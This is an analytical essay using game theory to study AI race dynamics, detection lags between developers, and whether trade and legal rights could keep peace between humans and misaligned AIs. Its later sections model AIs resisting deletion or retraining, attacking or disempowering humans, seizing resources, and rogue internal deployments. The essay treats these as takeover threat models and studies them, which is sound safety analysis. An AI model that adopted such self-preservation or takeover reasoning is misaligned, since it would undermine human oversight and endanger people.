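### Fear of the other side's fear

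Two parties can be dangerous to each other even when both would rather keep the peace, unlike the gunslingers, who would shoot even a peaceful opponent. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling imagines an armed homeowner who meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but either might, because he thinks the other might, or because he thinks the other might expect him to, and so on. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack and asked whether it could lead rational players to fight.

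In Schelling's main example, each player gets 1 if neither attacks and 0 if both do. A player who attacks alone gets 0.5, and the victim gets −0.5. Schelling then adds a probability P, known to both, that a player attacks even though it should not, whether through error, irrationality or a hidden preference for war. Writing h for the 0.5, peace holds if

P < 1 − h

With h = 0.5, the players can tolerate any risk below 50 percent. If a successful surprise attack were worth 0.9 and being its victim −0.9, they could tolerate only a risk below 10 percent.

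If P is below the limit for both players, neither has a reason to attack, and because both know this, neither has to worry that the other will attack out of fear. If P is above the limit for either player, both attack at once. Fear builds gradually between them only if being afraid makes them more likely to shoot. Real governments may act partly on calculation and partly on nervousness, especially in a crisis that leaves little time to think.

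Schelling's result also depends on both players knowing P and the payoffs. *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008) relaxes this assumption slightly. In its model, two groups decide in each period whether to attack, and peace continues until one does. Let V be the value of permanent peace, F the payoff from attacking a peaceful opponent, W the payoff when both attack together, and S the payoff from being attacked by surprise. If everyone knows the payoffs, peace can last as long as F is no greater than V. S does not affect this condition, because neither group expects a surprise attack.

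Now suppose each group gets its own, very slightly inaccurate reading of how valuable peace is in that period. For equally armed groups, peace is then sustainable only if

F + W − S < V

A group whose reading is on the borderline cannot tell whether its rival's reading is just above or just below it, so the rival is about as likely to attack as to stay peaceful. Peace then has the higher expected payoff only if V + S exceeds F + W, which is the same inequality. The extra term, W − S, measures the pre-emptive motive and remains in the condition even as the errors shrink toward zero.

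More weapons can therefore make peace less stable. The following payoffs are made up, with V set at 30:

| | F | W | S | F + W − S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few weapons | 24 | 12 | 8 | 28 |
| More weapons | 22 | 10 | 1 | 31 |
| Extremely destructive weapons | −18 | −19 | −20 | −17 |

Going from few weapons to more lowers the payoff from attacking first (F), but it makes being surprised so much worse that peace fails. Extremely destructive weapons restore peace because attacking first no longer gains much.

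The model also covers delayed intervention, in which outsiders stop any war after a certain time and impose a settlement. With full information, this makes peace harder to sustain than no intervention would, because the attacker keeps its early gains and escapes the long conflict that would have punished it. But with slight uncertainty, the promise of rescue also makes each side less afraid of a surprise attack. This can outweigh the first effect, especially if the victim would otherwise keep falling further behind.

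### Punishing the right party

Fear is harder to manage when a party cannot tell who attacked it, or whether anyone did. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) studies a defender that faces several possible attackers and wants to retaliate only against whoever attacked it. The defender might react to a false alarm, miss a real attack, or blame the wrong party.

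The threat of retaliation deters a potential attacker only to the extent that attacking makes retaliation more likely. If a government would retaliate against it 90 percent of the time if it attacked and 60 percent of the time if it did not, attacking adds only 30 percentage points to the risk. Retaliating on weak evidence can therefore weaken deterrence, because not attacking offers little protection.

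If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender also suspects the others less, which gives them more freedom to attack. Baliga and colleagues cite the cyberattack on the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics, in which, according to American officials, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses. An agreement with many members could have the same problem if a known cheat gives the others cover.

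In the model, reducing false alarms strengthens deterrence, but some other improvements in evidence can weaken it. Suppose that a government retaliates when it is at least 60 percent sure an alarm is real. If 70 of every 100 alarms are real, and it can't tell which, it retaliates after all of them. A new test then proves guilt in 35 of the 70 real cases. Only 54 percent of the other 65 alarms are real, so the government no longer retaliates after those. Guilty parties now face retaliation half as often as before, and some will attack more. The government could avoid this by committing in advance to a retaliation policy, though the best policy may still be milder after especially ambiguous attacks.

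The model does not include time, but a short response window makes the choice harder. Waiting for proof may leave it too late for a sanction to work, while acting early means punishing more innocent parties. *The strategy of conflict* describes the corresponding problem for a warning system, which may miss a real bomber or mistake a seagull for one. Spending more money can reduce both errors, but on a fixed budget, guarding against one makes the other more likely.

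### Closing a window before it opens

If both sides foresee a window of decisive advantage, they have a reason to deal with it beforehand. In the two-period example with p = 0.9, the rising state expects war and a payoff of 0.5. If it can credibly limit its strength so that p reaches only 0.75, it can keep 0.65 and leave its rival 1.35, which is better than war for both. Fearon notes that states in the old European balance of power sometimes let rivals make compensating gains for this reason. The limit has to be hard to undo, however, because the rising state would break a mere promise once it became stronger.

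The terms of a deal can also create a new shift of power. Finland refused to cede some small islands to the Soviet Union in 1939 partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. Breaking a transfer into small steps helps if each step changes the balance only a little, but a single mountain pass or technical breakthrough can change it all at once.

Protection makes the rising state's coming advantage less useful. If the declining state could ensure that a war in the second period would reduce the rising state's payoff by 0.3 instead of 0.1, peace would be possible however high p rose. Schelling adds that a state may gain by protecting its rival. If a successful surprise attack is profitable, a state can remove its rival's reason to strike first by visibly weakening its own ability to launch one, or by paying to improve the rival's warning system.

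The remaining option is force. It may be less effective than the models suggest, because a war in the models settles the dispute permanently. A strike that only delays a rival's program gains time but ends the agreement, and the declining state may face the same choice again later. In Gan's pause, the leader could take the milder step of restarting its own program before anyone had cheated, once it saw that the follower would soon be able to catch up faster than inspectors could detect it.

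Either move also ends the cooperation that the threat of punishment was meant to sustain, and cooperation can break down long before the move is made. Suppose both players in the repeated prisoner's dilemma expect a preventive attack after the tenth round, whatever they do until then. Cooperation then unravels from the tenth round back to the first, as it does when the players know which round is the last. A threat of force can support an agreement only if a party that complies can expect to be left alone, which is hard to promise to a rival whose growth is dangerous even when it is lawful.

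## Theory: AI developers who cannot see each other's progress

An AI company may have a model for months before anyone outside learns what it can do. A rival keeping to an agreed pace cannot respond to progress it does not know about, so the detection lag lasts at least as long as the company keeps the model secret. But a company that moves too fast may also cause a disaster that ruins everyone, including itself. The size of that shared risk strongly affects how long enforcement can be delayed before an agreement between developers breaks down.

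### The static race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known early model of an AI race, which does not include time. Each team has a randomly drawn capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, which succeeds with a probability equal to that team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity.

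Surprisingly, information makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, both choose complete safety if neither knows any capability, including its own. If each knows only its own capability, the formulas give a 33 percent chance of disaster. If each knows both capabilities, the chance rises to 42 percent, because a team that learns it is barely ahead cuts safety to stay ahead.

This result depends on the best-performing team always winning. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the contest and finds that public information about capabilities is safer than private information unless a small lead makes victory very likely. States that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, and this usually outweighs the danger from states that learn they are close.

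Neither model can represent enforcement delay, because each player chooses once and cannot respond to what the others do. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) has the same limitation. In its model, with enough competitors, firms race even when reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them.

### Racing and pacing when progress is visible

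In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms change course at any moment. The model has four parts:

- Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Its capability A is the sum of its past speeds.
- A safety threshold, which stands for what safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1.
- While the more advanced firm is above the threshold, a disaster can strike at a rate λ, the hazard, and end both firms' profits permanently. The hazard may grow with the distance above the threshold.
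- A firm's profit at each moment is e^(αA − βA′), where A′ is the rival's capability. Its own progress raises its profit at rate α, and the rival's progress lowers it at rate β, which is smaller than α.

Pacing means advancing along the threshold at speed g, which carries no risk. Suppose the hazard is λ everywhere above the threshold. If both firms race instead of pacing, they both face this hazard, but each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β). Racing is better for both if this extra growth is larger than λ. If its rival is already racing, a single firm gains (1 − g)α by racing too, because the rival's progress will hurt it whether or not it keeps up.

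Fudenberg and Koh's main theorem turns these two quantities into three regimes:

| Hazard | Equilibria in which firms respond only to the current state |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, with no permanent pacing |
| Between the two cutoffs | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not racing in every state |

If the hazard grows with distance, the theorem uses an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold equally valuable.

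Between the cutoffs, both firms prefer the pacing outcome, but neither can get it just by slowing down. In one of the paper's examples, a firm with a small lead can either race at once or keep to the safe pace until its rival catches up. If the rival will go on racing anyway, the safe pace earns the leader 0.3396 and racing earns it 0.3448, a small difference but enough to make it race.

Faster safety research helps because it reduces the extra growth from racing. With α = 2 and β = 1, raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the first cutoff from 0.5 to 0.1 and the second from 1 to 0.2.

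The "pacing" equilibrium does not always lead to safety, however. A model that is already above the threshold stays dangerous during a pause, so firms that wait for safety research forgo growth without immediately removing the risk. With the same α and β, g = 0.5, a discount rate of 3 and a hazard of 2, two equally advanced firms go back to racing if they would have to wait longer than about 0.28 units of time, even though the hazard is twice the upper cutoff. An agreement that comes too late may therefore fail even between firms that would have kept it had it come earlier.

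Cooperation itself can also be dangerous. If the firms are patient enough, the threat of a permanent race can support an agreement to take turns, with one firm racing above the threshold while the other waits. Both earn more this way than by pacing, because each profits from long periods in which its rival stands still. Timely punishment makes more agreements possible, including some the public would not want.

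### A lead that stays hidden

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm's progress becomes visible only when it deploys a model, after a lag of L. Profits and risk also begin at deployment. A firm that secretly races while its rival paces builds up a lead of L(1 − g) before the rival learns of it. The rival then retaliates by racing too, which stops the defector from pulling further ahead and makes its profits grow more slowly. But neither firm can go faster than 1, so the lead never shrinks.

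The following example is not in the paper, though it borrows payoff parameters from one of the paper's figures: α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate r of 3. The hazard λ is constant above the threshold. Pacing forever is then worth

1/(r − g(α − β)) = 1/2.5 = 0.4

While the rival still paces, a racing firm's profits grow at a rate of 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. After subtracting this from the discount rate and adding the hazard, their expected present value shrinks at a rate of 1.5 + λ. Once the rival races as well, profits grow at a rate of only 1, so the value shrinks at 2 + λ. Defecting is therefore worth

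B(L) = (1 − x)/(1.5 + λ) + x/(2 + λ), where x = e^(−(1.5 + λ)L)

This is a weighted average of racing against a rival that never responds and racing against one that responds immediately. A longer lag puts more weight on the first. Setting B(L) equal to 0.4 and solving for L gives the longest lag at which pacing survives:

L* = −ln[0.8(1 − λ)(2 + λ)] / (1.5 + λ)

| Hazard | Longest tolerable lag | Defector's lead after that lag |
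|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None | – |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| 1 or more | No limit | – |

At a hazard of 0.75, for example, racing is worth 0.444 if the rival never responds and 0.364 if it responds immediately. Pacing is worth 0.4, so racing is better only if the defector can stay hidden long enough. At a hazard of 1, racing is worth 1/2.5 = 0.4 even if the rival never responds, so racing in secret is no better than pacing.

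In the ordinary repeated game, the longest delay in punishment that would still deter defection depended on how impatient the defector was and how much it gained. Here, the defector also might not survive its own breach. This shared risk partly deters defection, as a sanction would, and it does so without inspectors because the risk begins as soon as the defector's model goes into use.

The two deterrents complement each other. Below a hazard of 1, a firm that discovers a breach prefers to race, so its threat to retaliate is credible. Above 1, it prefers not to race, but the threat is no longer needed. With a hidden lag, joint racing remains an equilibrium at every hazard, because a firm that slows down alone does not reduce the risk while its rival sets the pace.

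At a hazard of 0.6, raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the tolerable lag from 0.09 to 0.28, and at g = 0.7 there is no limit on the lag. Paying for safety research can therefore substitute for faster inspections. More intense rivalry can also increase the tolerable lag, because the rival's retaliation then harms the defector more. At a hazard of 0.75, raising β from 1 to 1.5 increases it from 0.27 to 0.37.

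The rates and tolerable lags depend on how long a unit of time is. If a unit is ten years, the discount rate is 30 percent a year, the hazards in the middle three rows are 6, 7.5 and 9.5 percent a year, and the tolerable lags are about 10 months, 2.7 years and 8.7 years. If a unit is one year, everything happens ten times as fast, and the lags shrink to about 1, 3 and 10 months. An inspection system that takes six months could then be too slow in a row where it would have been quick enough with ten-year units.

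This raises the discount rate along with the pace of the technology. A company would behave differently if its technology accelerated while its patience stayed the same. The model cannot always describe that case, because it requires the discount rate to exceed α − β.

### How long companies can keep progress hidden

OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it and kept o1, an early model trained to reason at length, secret for ten months, according to Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get*. With a unit of ten years, both lags are short enough for pacing to survive at a hazard of 0.6. With a unit of one year, pacing survives the ten-month lag only if the hazard is close to 0.95 or higher. Redwood Research adds that companies have since tended to release models soon after training and testing them, mainly because of competition.

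That tendency may not last. In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that staff at both companies worried about unreleased models. A company that holds back a dangerous model protects the public from it, but also makes its own progress harder for rivals to see. An agreement to slow down could make progress even harder to see by weakening the commercial pressure to release.

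In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a hidden lead grows only in proportion to the lag. It could grow faster if a company uses each secret AI model to build a better one. Dario Amodei has suggested a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a new model to help develop a more capable one. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would also require the company to offer the model to the public for at least 90 days first. This would limit how many generations ahead a company could get in secret, provided someone could check that it was not using the model early.

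Fudenberg and Koh suggest instead placing outside evaluators inside companies, such as Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. This has already begun, and according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), its first Frontier Risk Report drew on access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. But that assessment covered February and March and came out on May 19. To shorten the lag, an evaluator would have to report its findings much sooner, and the company's rivals would have to trust it.

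The same assessment casts doubt on one of the model's assumptions. METR concluded that AI agents in use inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission. If undeployed models are dangerous, a secret defector exposes its rivals to a danger they cannot see, but it also bears some of the risk itself before it earns anything, which makes defecting less attractive.

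### When nobody can tell that a rival has stopped

Secrecy can also hide compliance. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Amodei both said they would favor a pause if every competitor joined. But a company that stops first gains little until the others notice. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies this problem in a different model, in which two firms advance at full speed until they stop, and can never restart. Development creates the danger, so the risk ends once both firms have stopped.

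If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, there is a limit to how far they go. At some point the hazard is high enough that a firm would stop even if it expected its rival to stay where it is. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too, so neither goes further.

Now suppose the news takes a random amount of time to arrive. Until it does, the firm that stopped loses ground to its rival and still faces the risk that the rival will cause a disaster. The values below come from the paper's example, in which the hazard is 1, the discount rate 0.1, α is 0.5 and β is 0.25:

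| Outcome | Value to a firm |
|---|---|
| Both firms stop now | 10 |
| Both race until disaster | 1.18 |
| It stops and its rival never does | 0.74 |

If the average lag is longer than 15 units of time, neither firm gains by stopping first if its rival will keep racing until it learns of the stop. Racing forever is then an equilibrium, and it leads to certain disaster. But both firms stopping immediately is also an equilibrium, so slow monitoring does not force them to race.

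The limit of 15 is long compared with the average time to disaster in a race, which is 1. With a lag of 15, the news arrives before the disaster only one time in 16. A firm will still take that chance because joint stopping is worth so much more than racing. The shared disaster again makes cooperation possible despite delays that would otherwise seem to rule it out.

Even with faster monitoring, each firm would still like the other to stop first, because the one that holds out keeps improving its product until it learns that the other has stopped. This is a war of attrition, in which both firms lose by waiting and the last to give up gets the prize. The prize shrinks as the lag gets shorter, since the last firm to stop has less time to improve its product before it learns that it has won. In the example, when the lag is short, holding out is worth about as much as the firms lose by racing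 for one average lag.

When monitoring is fast enough, the firms stop in every equilibrium. On average, they overshoot the point where they would have stopped with perfect information by an amount at most roughly proportional to the monitoring lag. This bound is fairly loose, since with an average lag of 0.01 the paper's formula allows an expected overshoot of up to 0.18, which means a chance of disaster of at most about 18 percent.

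Faster detection has a less welcome effect if the rival might never stop at all. Fudenberg and Koh call such a rival "crazy", but a company that sincerely believed there was no danger would act the same way. Rational firms could then cooperate in two ways:

- Both stop at an agreed time. The temptation is to keep going and stop only after seeing proof that the other has stopped. Faster news makes waiting for proof cheaper, so this arrangement becomes harder to sustain.
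- One stops first and hopes that the other follows. Faster news brings a rational rival's response sooner, so this becomes easier.

The table shows how likely a firm must think it is that its rival is rational for each arrangement to work, using the paper's formulas and the same parameters:

| Average lag | Stopping together | Stopping first |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 18% | 8% |
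| 0.1 | 48% | 5% |

Suppose two rational firms each think there is an 8.3 percent chance that the other is rational. With a monitoring lag of 4, they can stop together. With a lag of 2, they cannot stop together, neither gains by stopping first, and every equilibrium ends in disaster. With a lag of 0.5, a firm gains by stopping first, and racing forever is no longer an equilibrium. A partial improvement in monitoring, such as cutting the lag from 4 to 2, can therefore be worse than none.

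In this example, the harmful effect occurs only if firms think their rival is about 7 to 12 percent likely to be rational. With a hazard of 0.6 instead of 1, the range moves to about 34 to 42 percent, which is more plausible but still narrow. The result is a reason to build trust along with inspections, but only a weak reason to avoid faster inspections.

The two kinds of secrecy call for different evidence. A company needs to know when its rival is advancing to deter breaches, and when its rival is not advancing to stop safely itself. Confirming that a rival is not advancing can be harder, because a single undeclared training run proves a breach, while proving compliance requires ruling out every place where such a run could be hidden.

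### More rivals, and rivals that can lose for good

Both models have only two firms. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models three labs, each of which takes into account only part of the danger it creates. In an illustrative scenario, racing labs take 18 months to go from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common speed limit would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4 percent. Adding labs makes each one more eager to race.

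The labs in Gan's model would slow to the coordinated pace without a rule if each published all its findings immediately, because none would have a lead to protect. If they only let rivals observe their progress, the leader would still be ahead. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and their publications would also reach foreign competitors that had not agreed to anything.

The exact payoffs are also assumptions. Fudenberg and Koh show that, with visible progress, the basic comparison between pacing and racing also holds for other profit functions, but their lag formula uses the exponential one. In the model, both firms also know the hazard and can see where the safety threshold is. Real developers disagree about both, and in the example above, a firm that believes the hazard is 0.4 will race even if the true figure is 2.

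The most important assumption is that a disaster ruins both firms equally. Suppose the hazard is 0.95, but half of all disasters would leave the defector's profits untouched. The defector then acts as if the hazard were 0.475, and no lag is short enough to deter it. A company could be in this position if most of the harm fell on the public, or if it expected a government rescue.

A defector in these models also never eliminates its rival. If it could, the shared hazard might no longer deter it, because a firm without a competitor is free to slow down. In the example with α = 2 and β = 1, a firm that paces alone while its rival stands still forever gets 1/(3 − 1) = 0.5, compared with 0.4 when both pace. This holds at any hazard because pacing is safe.

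Shared danger can deter a long race for dominance without deterring a short one. Suppose the hazard is 2, twice the level at which pacing survived every lag. A developer could race in secret for 0.03 units of time, freeze its rival's progress permanently, pause until safety research has caught up, and then pace alone. After allowing for the risk along the way, this plan is worth about 0.44, so the developer defects. If freezing its rival took 0.1 units of racing, the plan would be worth only about 0.35, and the developer would keep to the agreement.

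## Theory: would trade and law keep peace between humans and AIs?

An AI with its own goals could also be a defector that nobody can punish in time. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) examine whether trade and legal rights would keep the peace. They model humans and AIs as two players in a game and ask how the law changes what each would gain from attacking.

The AIs in the game are misaligned, meaning their goals differ at least partly from human goals. They are strong enough to have a chance of defeating humanity but not to be sure of it. Salib and Goldstein think that humans can switch off weaker AIs and that no law would restrain much stronger ones.

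### Why both sides would attack under current law

Today, an AI is its owner's property, and the owner may delete or retrain it at will. A company would gladly replace an AI that shares 40 percent of its goals with one that shares 80 percent. The old AI could then no longer pursue its own goals, so it has a reason to resist, and the police and the government would side with the company. Salib and Goldstein give the players these payoffs:

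| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

This is the earlier prisoner's dilemma with every payoff multiplied by a thousand, so both sides attack and get 1,000.

In the model, human attacks include shutting an AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. Every attack is treated as an attempt to disempower the other side permanently, because a limited attack would invite a counterattack. For example, an AI that killed only the executive about to shut it down would then face a counterattack from everyone else. Legal penalties would do little to deter such an AI, since it already expects to be deleted.

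### Why a right not to be deleted is fragile

One remedy is to give AIs basic negative rights, such as a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed. Their owners could still make them work on human projects nearly all the time. Salib and Goldstein suppose that such rights raise an obedient AI's payoff from 0 to 1,500 and lower the humans' payoff from 5,000 to 3,500. The AI then does better by obeying (1,500) than by fighting (1,000), and humans do better by exploiting it (3,500) than by leaving it alone (3,000).

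This peace depends on the exact numbers. The AIs will fight unless the rights transfer more than 1,000 to them, and humans must keep more than 3,000 or they will stop exploiting the AIs. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer could satisfy both conditions. The peace would also fail if humans became kinder and left the AIs alone, because an AI could then gain 5,000 by attacking humans.

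A bigger problem is that everything these rights give to AIs comes out of the humans' share. AIs would expect humans to withdraw the rights when that became profitable. Humans who expected AIs to grow stronger would also have a reason to crush them early. The same commitment problem can cause preventive wars between states.

### Peace through repeated trade

Humans and AIs could not secure peace by signing a contract not to attack each other, because if one side broke it and won, the loser would have no court left to sue in. Salib and Goldstein therefore focus instead on contracts for ordinary goods and services. For example, humans might sell an AI computing time to use as it likes in return for designing a vaccine. If either side fails to deliver, the courts still exist and can enforce the contract.

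In the paper's example, an honest exchange is worth 3 to each side. A side that takes the other's goods or money and gives nothing back gets 5. If the victim can sue, it gets only 2, so both sides prefer to keep the deal. AIs would also need property rights, or they could not keep what they earned. They would need tort rights, which let victims sue for harm, because otherwise humans could extort an AI's services by threatening to destroy it.

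A single trade is worth 3 to each side, far less than the 5,000 from a successful attack. But the two sides can trade repeatedly, while an attack ends the game. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, and Salib and Goldstein conclude that peaceful trade is then the better strategy.

The figure of 1,667 trades doesn't account for discounting. The paper says that including it would generally just raise the number of trades required, but this is true only if players are patient enough. If δ is the discount factor from one trade to the next, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. This means the discount rate can be at most about 22 percent a year with one trade a day, or about 0.7 percent with one trade a month. If a player's rate is higher, no number of trades is enough. But a real economy would involve a huge number of contracts at once, so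 impatience may not be the main difficulty.

A more serious problem is that an attack at any point sets the attacker's total payoff to 5,000, even if it has already earned more than that from trade. The paper's appendix has a three-round version in which each round of trade yields 4 and a surprise attack yields 10. Both sides trade in the last round because three rounds of trade yield 12, which is more than 10. But an attacker that kept the 8 it had already earned would end up with 18, so it would attack in the last round. Expecting this, each side would attack in the round before, and so on back to the first.

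Real attackers would usually keep what they had gained, including the knowledge and computing power they had bought, so only the prospect of losing future trade can deter them. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge in a footnote that cooperation requires a game with no known last round.

The model also lets the benefits of trade grow without limit, while the winner of a war gets 5,000 once. But a victorious AI could keep using the captured resources to produce more. If it could gain more than 3 per round this way, the total from trade would never exceed the total from war, however patient the AI was. So the argument holds only if the AI would gain more from trading with humans than from using their resources itself, after allowing for the losses and risks of war.

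Even if this is true, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack gets 1,000 by fighting and 0 by trading. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 in total, a side prefers to trade only if it thinks the other is at least 50 percent likely to trade too. If trade is worth 10,000, 17 percent is enough. Salib and Goldstein want humans to grant AIs rights before they become dangerous, partly because humans would then be giving up control they could still keep, and that sacrifice would make their peaceful intentions believable.

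### What humans could still sell

An AI might trade with humans for the resources they own, but only until those resources had changed hands. After that, peace would depend on the value of human labor. Salib and Goldstein argue that human labor could stay valuable even if AIs were better at every task, because of comparative advantage. For example, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could prepare a tax return in half an hour would lose $500 of billable work by doing it. Paying an accountant $300 is cheaper, even if the accountant is slower.

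Humans do not need AI chips to live, so an AI that is short of chips could hire them to maintain its servers and save its computing power for more valuable work. But humans do need energy, so an AI that is short of energy would do better to seize the power supply and maintain the servers itself. Whether the AI trades therefore depends partly on which resource is scarce and how capable the AI is.

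In the interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, podcast host Daniel Filan raised two further problems. Comparative advantage guarantees that some trade is profitable, but the wage could be too low for a human to live on. An AI might also find explaining a task to a human more trouble than doing it. Salib agreed that both could happen. Peace could break down before these problems arose, because it requires both sides to believe that profitable trade may continue indefinitely.

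### When one side's chances suddenly improve

Salib and Goldstein's payoff of 5,000 already allows for the risk that an attack fails, so their table cannot show what happens when that risk changes. A simple extension, which is not in the paper, is to value a successful attack at 5,000 and a failed one at 0. An attack that succeeds with probability p is then worth 5,000p. If peace is worth 3,000, attacking is better than peace when p is above 60 percent. If trade adds 1,000 to the value of peace, the threshold rises to 80 percent.

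So trade helps, but a jump in the AI's chances from 50 to 90 percent would still make attacking worthwhile. The same advance might also let the AI produce more with captured resources. Suppose this raises the value of success to 8,000:

| Value of peace | Attack pays above, if success is worth 5,000 | Attack pays above, if success is worth 8,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 60% | 38% |
| 4,000 | 80% | 50% |
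| 5,000 | Never | 63% |

A more capable AI might also produce better goods to trade, which would raise the value of peace. Whether the value of peace grows faster than the value of defecting depends on how much the AI's new abilities still rely on human partners.

If humans foresee a jump in an AI's power, war can start before the jump happens. Suppose peace is worth 4,000 to each side and winning a war is worth 5,000. Everyone knows that the AI has a 50 percent chance of winning today and will have a 90 percent chance next year. Attacking next year will be worth 4,500 to the AI, so it will attack, leaving humans with a 10 percent chance of winning, worth 500. Attacking today gives humans a 50 percent chance, worth 2,500, so they attack, although both sides would have preferred lasting peace. An AI that foresees this has a reason to attack even sooner.

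When Filan asked how worried people should be that trade would end in war, Salib answered "medium worried" and agreed that if everyone can see a war coming at a known date, it starts now. The paper claims that rights based on trade avoid the trap that undermines basic negative rights. That claim holds only as long as both sides expect peace to remain worth more than an attack.

Salib and Goldstein offer several ways to slow such a shift or make it less useful:

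- **Withholding some rights.** AIs would get no right to improve themselves, to copy themselves without oversight or to keep their activities fully private. The paper warns that self-improvement in particular could change the payoffs suddenly.
- **Imposing duties.** AIs might have to log what they use computing power for and share copies of their weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. The penalty for a breach would depend on how much it helped the AI toward a position beyond control, even if it had not yet harmed anyone.
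- **Making victory less valuable.** Humans could build a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs seized power. If this cut the value of a successful attack from 5,000 to 3,500, a peace worth 4,000 would be better than certain victory.

Penalties can deter an AI that has property and future contracts to lose, which is an advantage of giving it rights. But inspectors have to discover a forbidden improvement, and a court has to act on it, before the AI can ignore the court. The threat to chip production does not need a court, but the system that carries it out has to survive the attack, and the AI has to believe that the system will work.

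Trade could fund a shift in power toward AIs, since an AI could spend its earnings on research or weapons. Salib and Goldstein recognize that an AI might use its rights to become so strong that it no longer needed peace. They reply that the same AI would otherwise have attacked while it was weaker, so granting rights at worst delays the war. The later war could be much worse for humans, however. The reply also assumes that humans could not have controlled the AI without giving it rights. If they could have, granting rights might create a new danger.

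### Would AIs protect human property for their own sake?

A related argument would apply even if human labor were worthless. In *Prefer Law to Values*, Robin Hanson (2009) compares humans in a world of far more capable robots to retirees choosing a country to live in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mainly want neighbors who respect their property. Hanson thinks humans could prosper if robots kept the peace with them using the same law that robots used among themselves. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson adds that modest savings and secure property rights could support many surviving descendants, even among much richer people.

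Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* explains why AIs might want to keep such a law. The other 49 American states could amend the constitution to take all of Alaska's property, worth about a trillion dollars, and Alaska could not stop them. Assadi argues that they don't, mainly because nobody would trust property rights afterward and the economy would collapse. Similarly, an AI that helped to rob humans would have to wonder whether it would be robbed next. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Filan asked whether this meant humans would live off land and company shares while AIs did practically all the work, and Assadi agreed.

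A made-up example shows how much AIs would have to fear losing their own wealth before that fear stopped them from robbing humans. Suppose humans own 30 percent of all wealth and ten equally rich AIs own 7 percent each. If the AIs divide the human share equally, each will own 10 percent. A safe 7 percent is worth as much on average as a 70 percent chance of keeping 10 percent. So each AI gains on average if the robbery adds less than 30 percentage points to its own risk of losing everything. If humans owned only 5 percent, an added risk of just over 5 points would deter the AIs. Humans would be safer if they were relatively poor, at least if robbing them cost nothing and left the economy intact.

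The objection is that robbing humans might not make AIs fear one another. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that nobody takes a farmer for a thief for collecting eggs from his own hens. AIs could respect each other's property but not humans'. They might inspect each other's minds for hostile plans, or jointly build a successor they all trusted. Humans could not judge whether the successor's design was safe for them. In the example, reliable inspection would reduce the added risk to almost zero, and the AIs would then take even a small human share.

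If one AI surpasses everyone, no one can enforce rules against it, and it does not need anyone's trust. Assadi concedes that the argument fails in this case, or if AIs can coordinate perfectly. Yudkowsky and Soares call it a hard question whether a single dominant AI will emerge. The disagreement is therefore partly about how fast AI will improve and how evenly its power will spread. The speed of takeoff is uncertain, but in early 2026 Assadi put the chance of a rapid software-driven takeoff at 5 to 10 percent.

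### Whether humans can stay inside the arrangement

Assadi doubts that AIs could verify each other as easily as Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, because neural networks are hard to understand even from the inside. Sharing their weights would not settle every doubt, and one party could hide a back door in an AI built to enforce a treaty. Private information and commitment problems could also defeat bargaining between AIs, as they can between states. These are good reasons to expect imperfect coordination, but AIs would need only enough trust to agree on how to divide human property.

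Assadi also argues that large differences in sophistication do not usually lead to robbery. Amazon is far better organized than a man selling ice cream on a beach, yet it does not seize his goods. However, both are subject to a legal system that neither controls. Assadi's examples include much worse outcomes between groups that shared no legal system, such as when British colonists nearly destroyed the Tasmanians.

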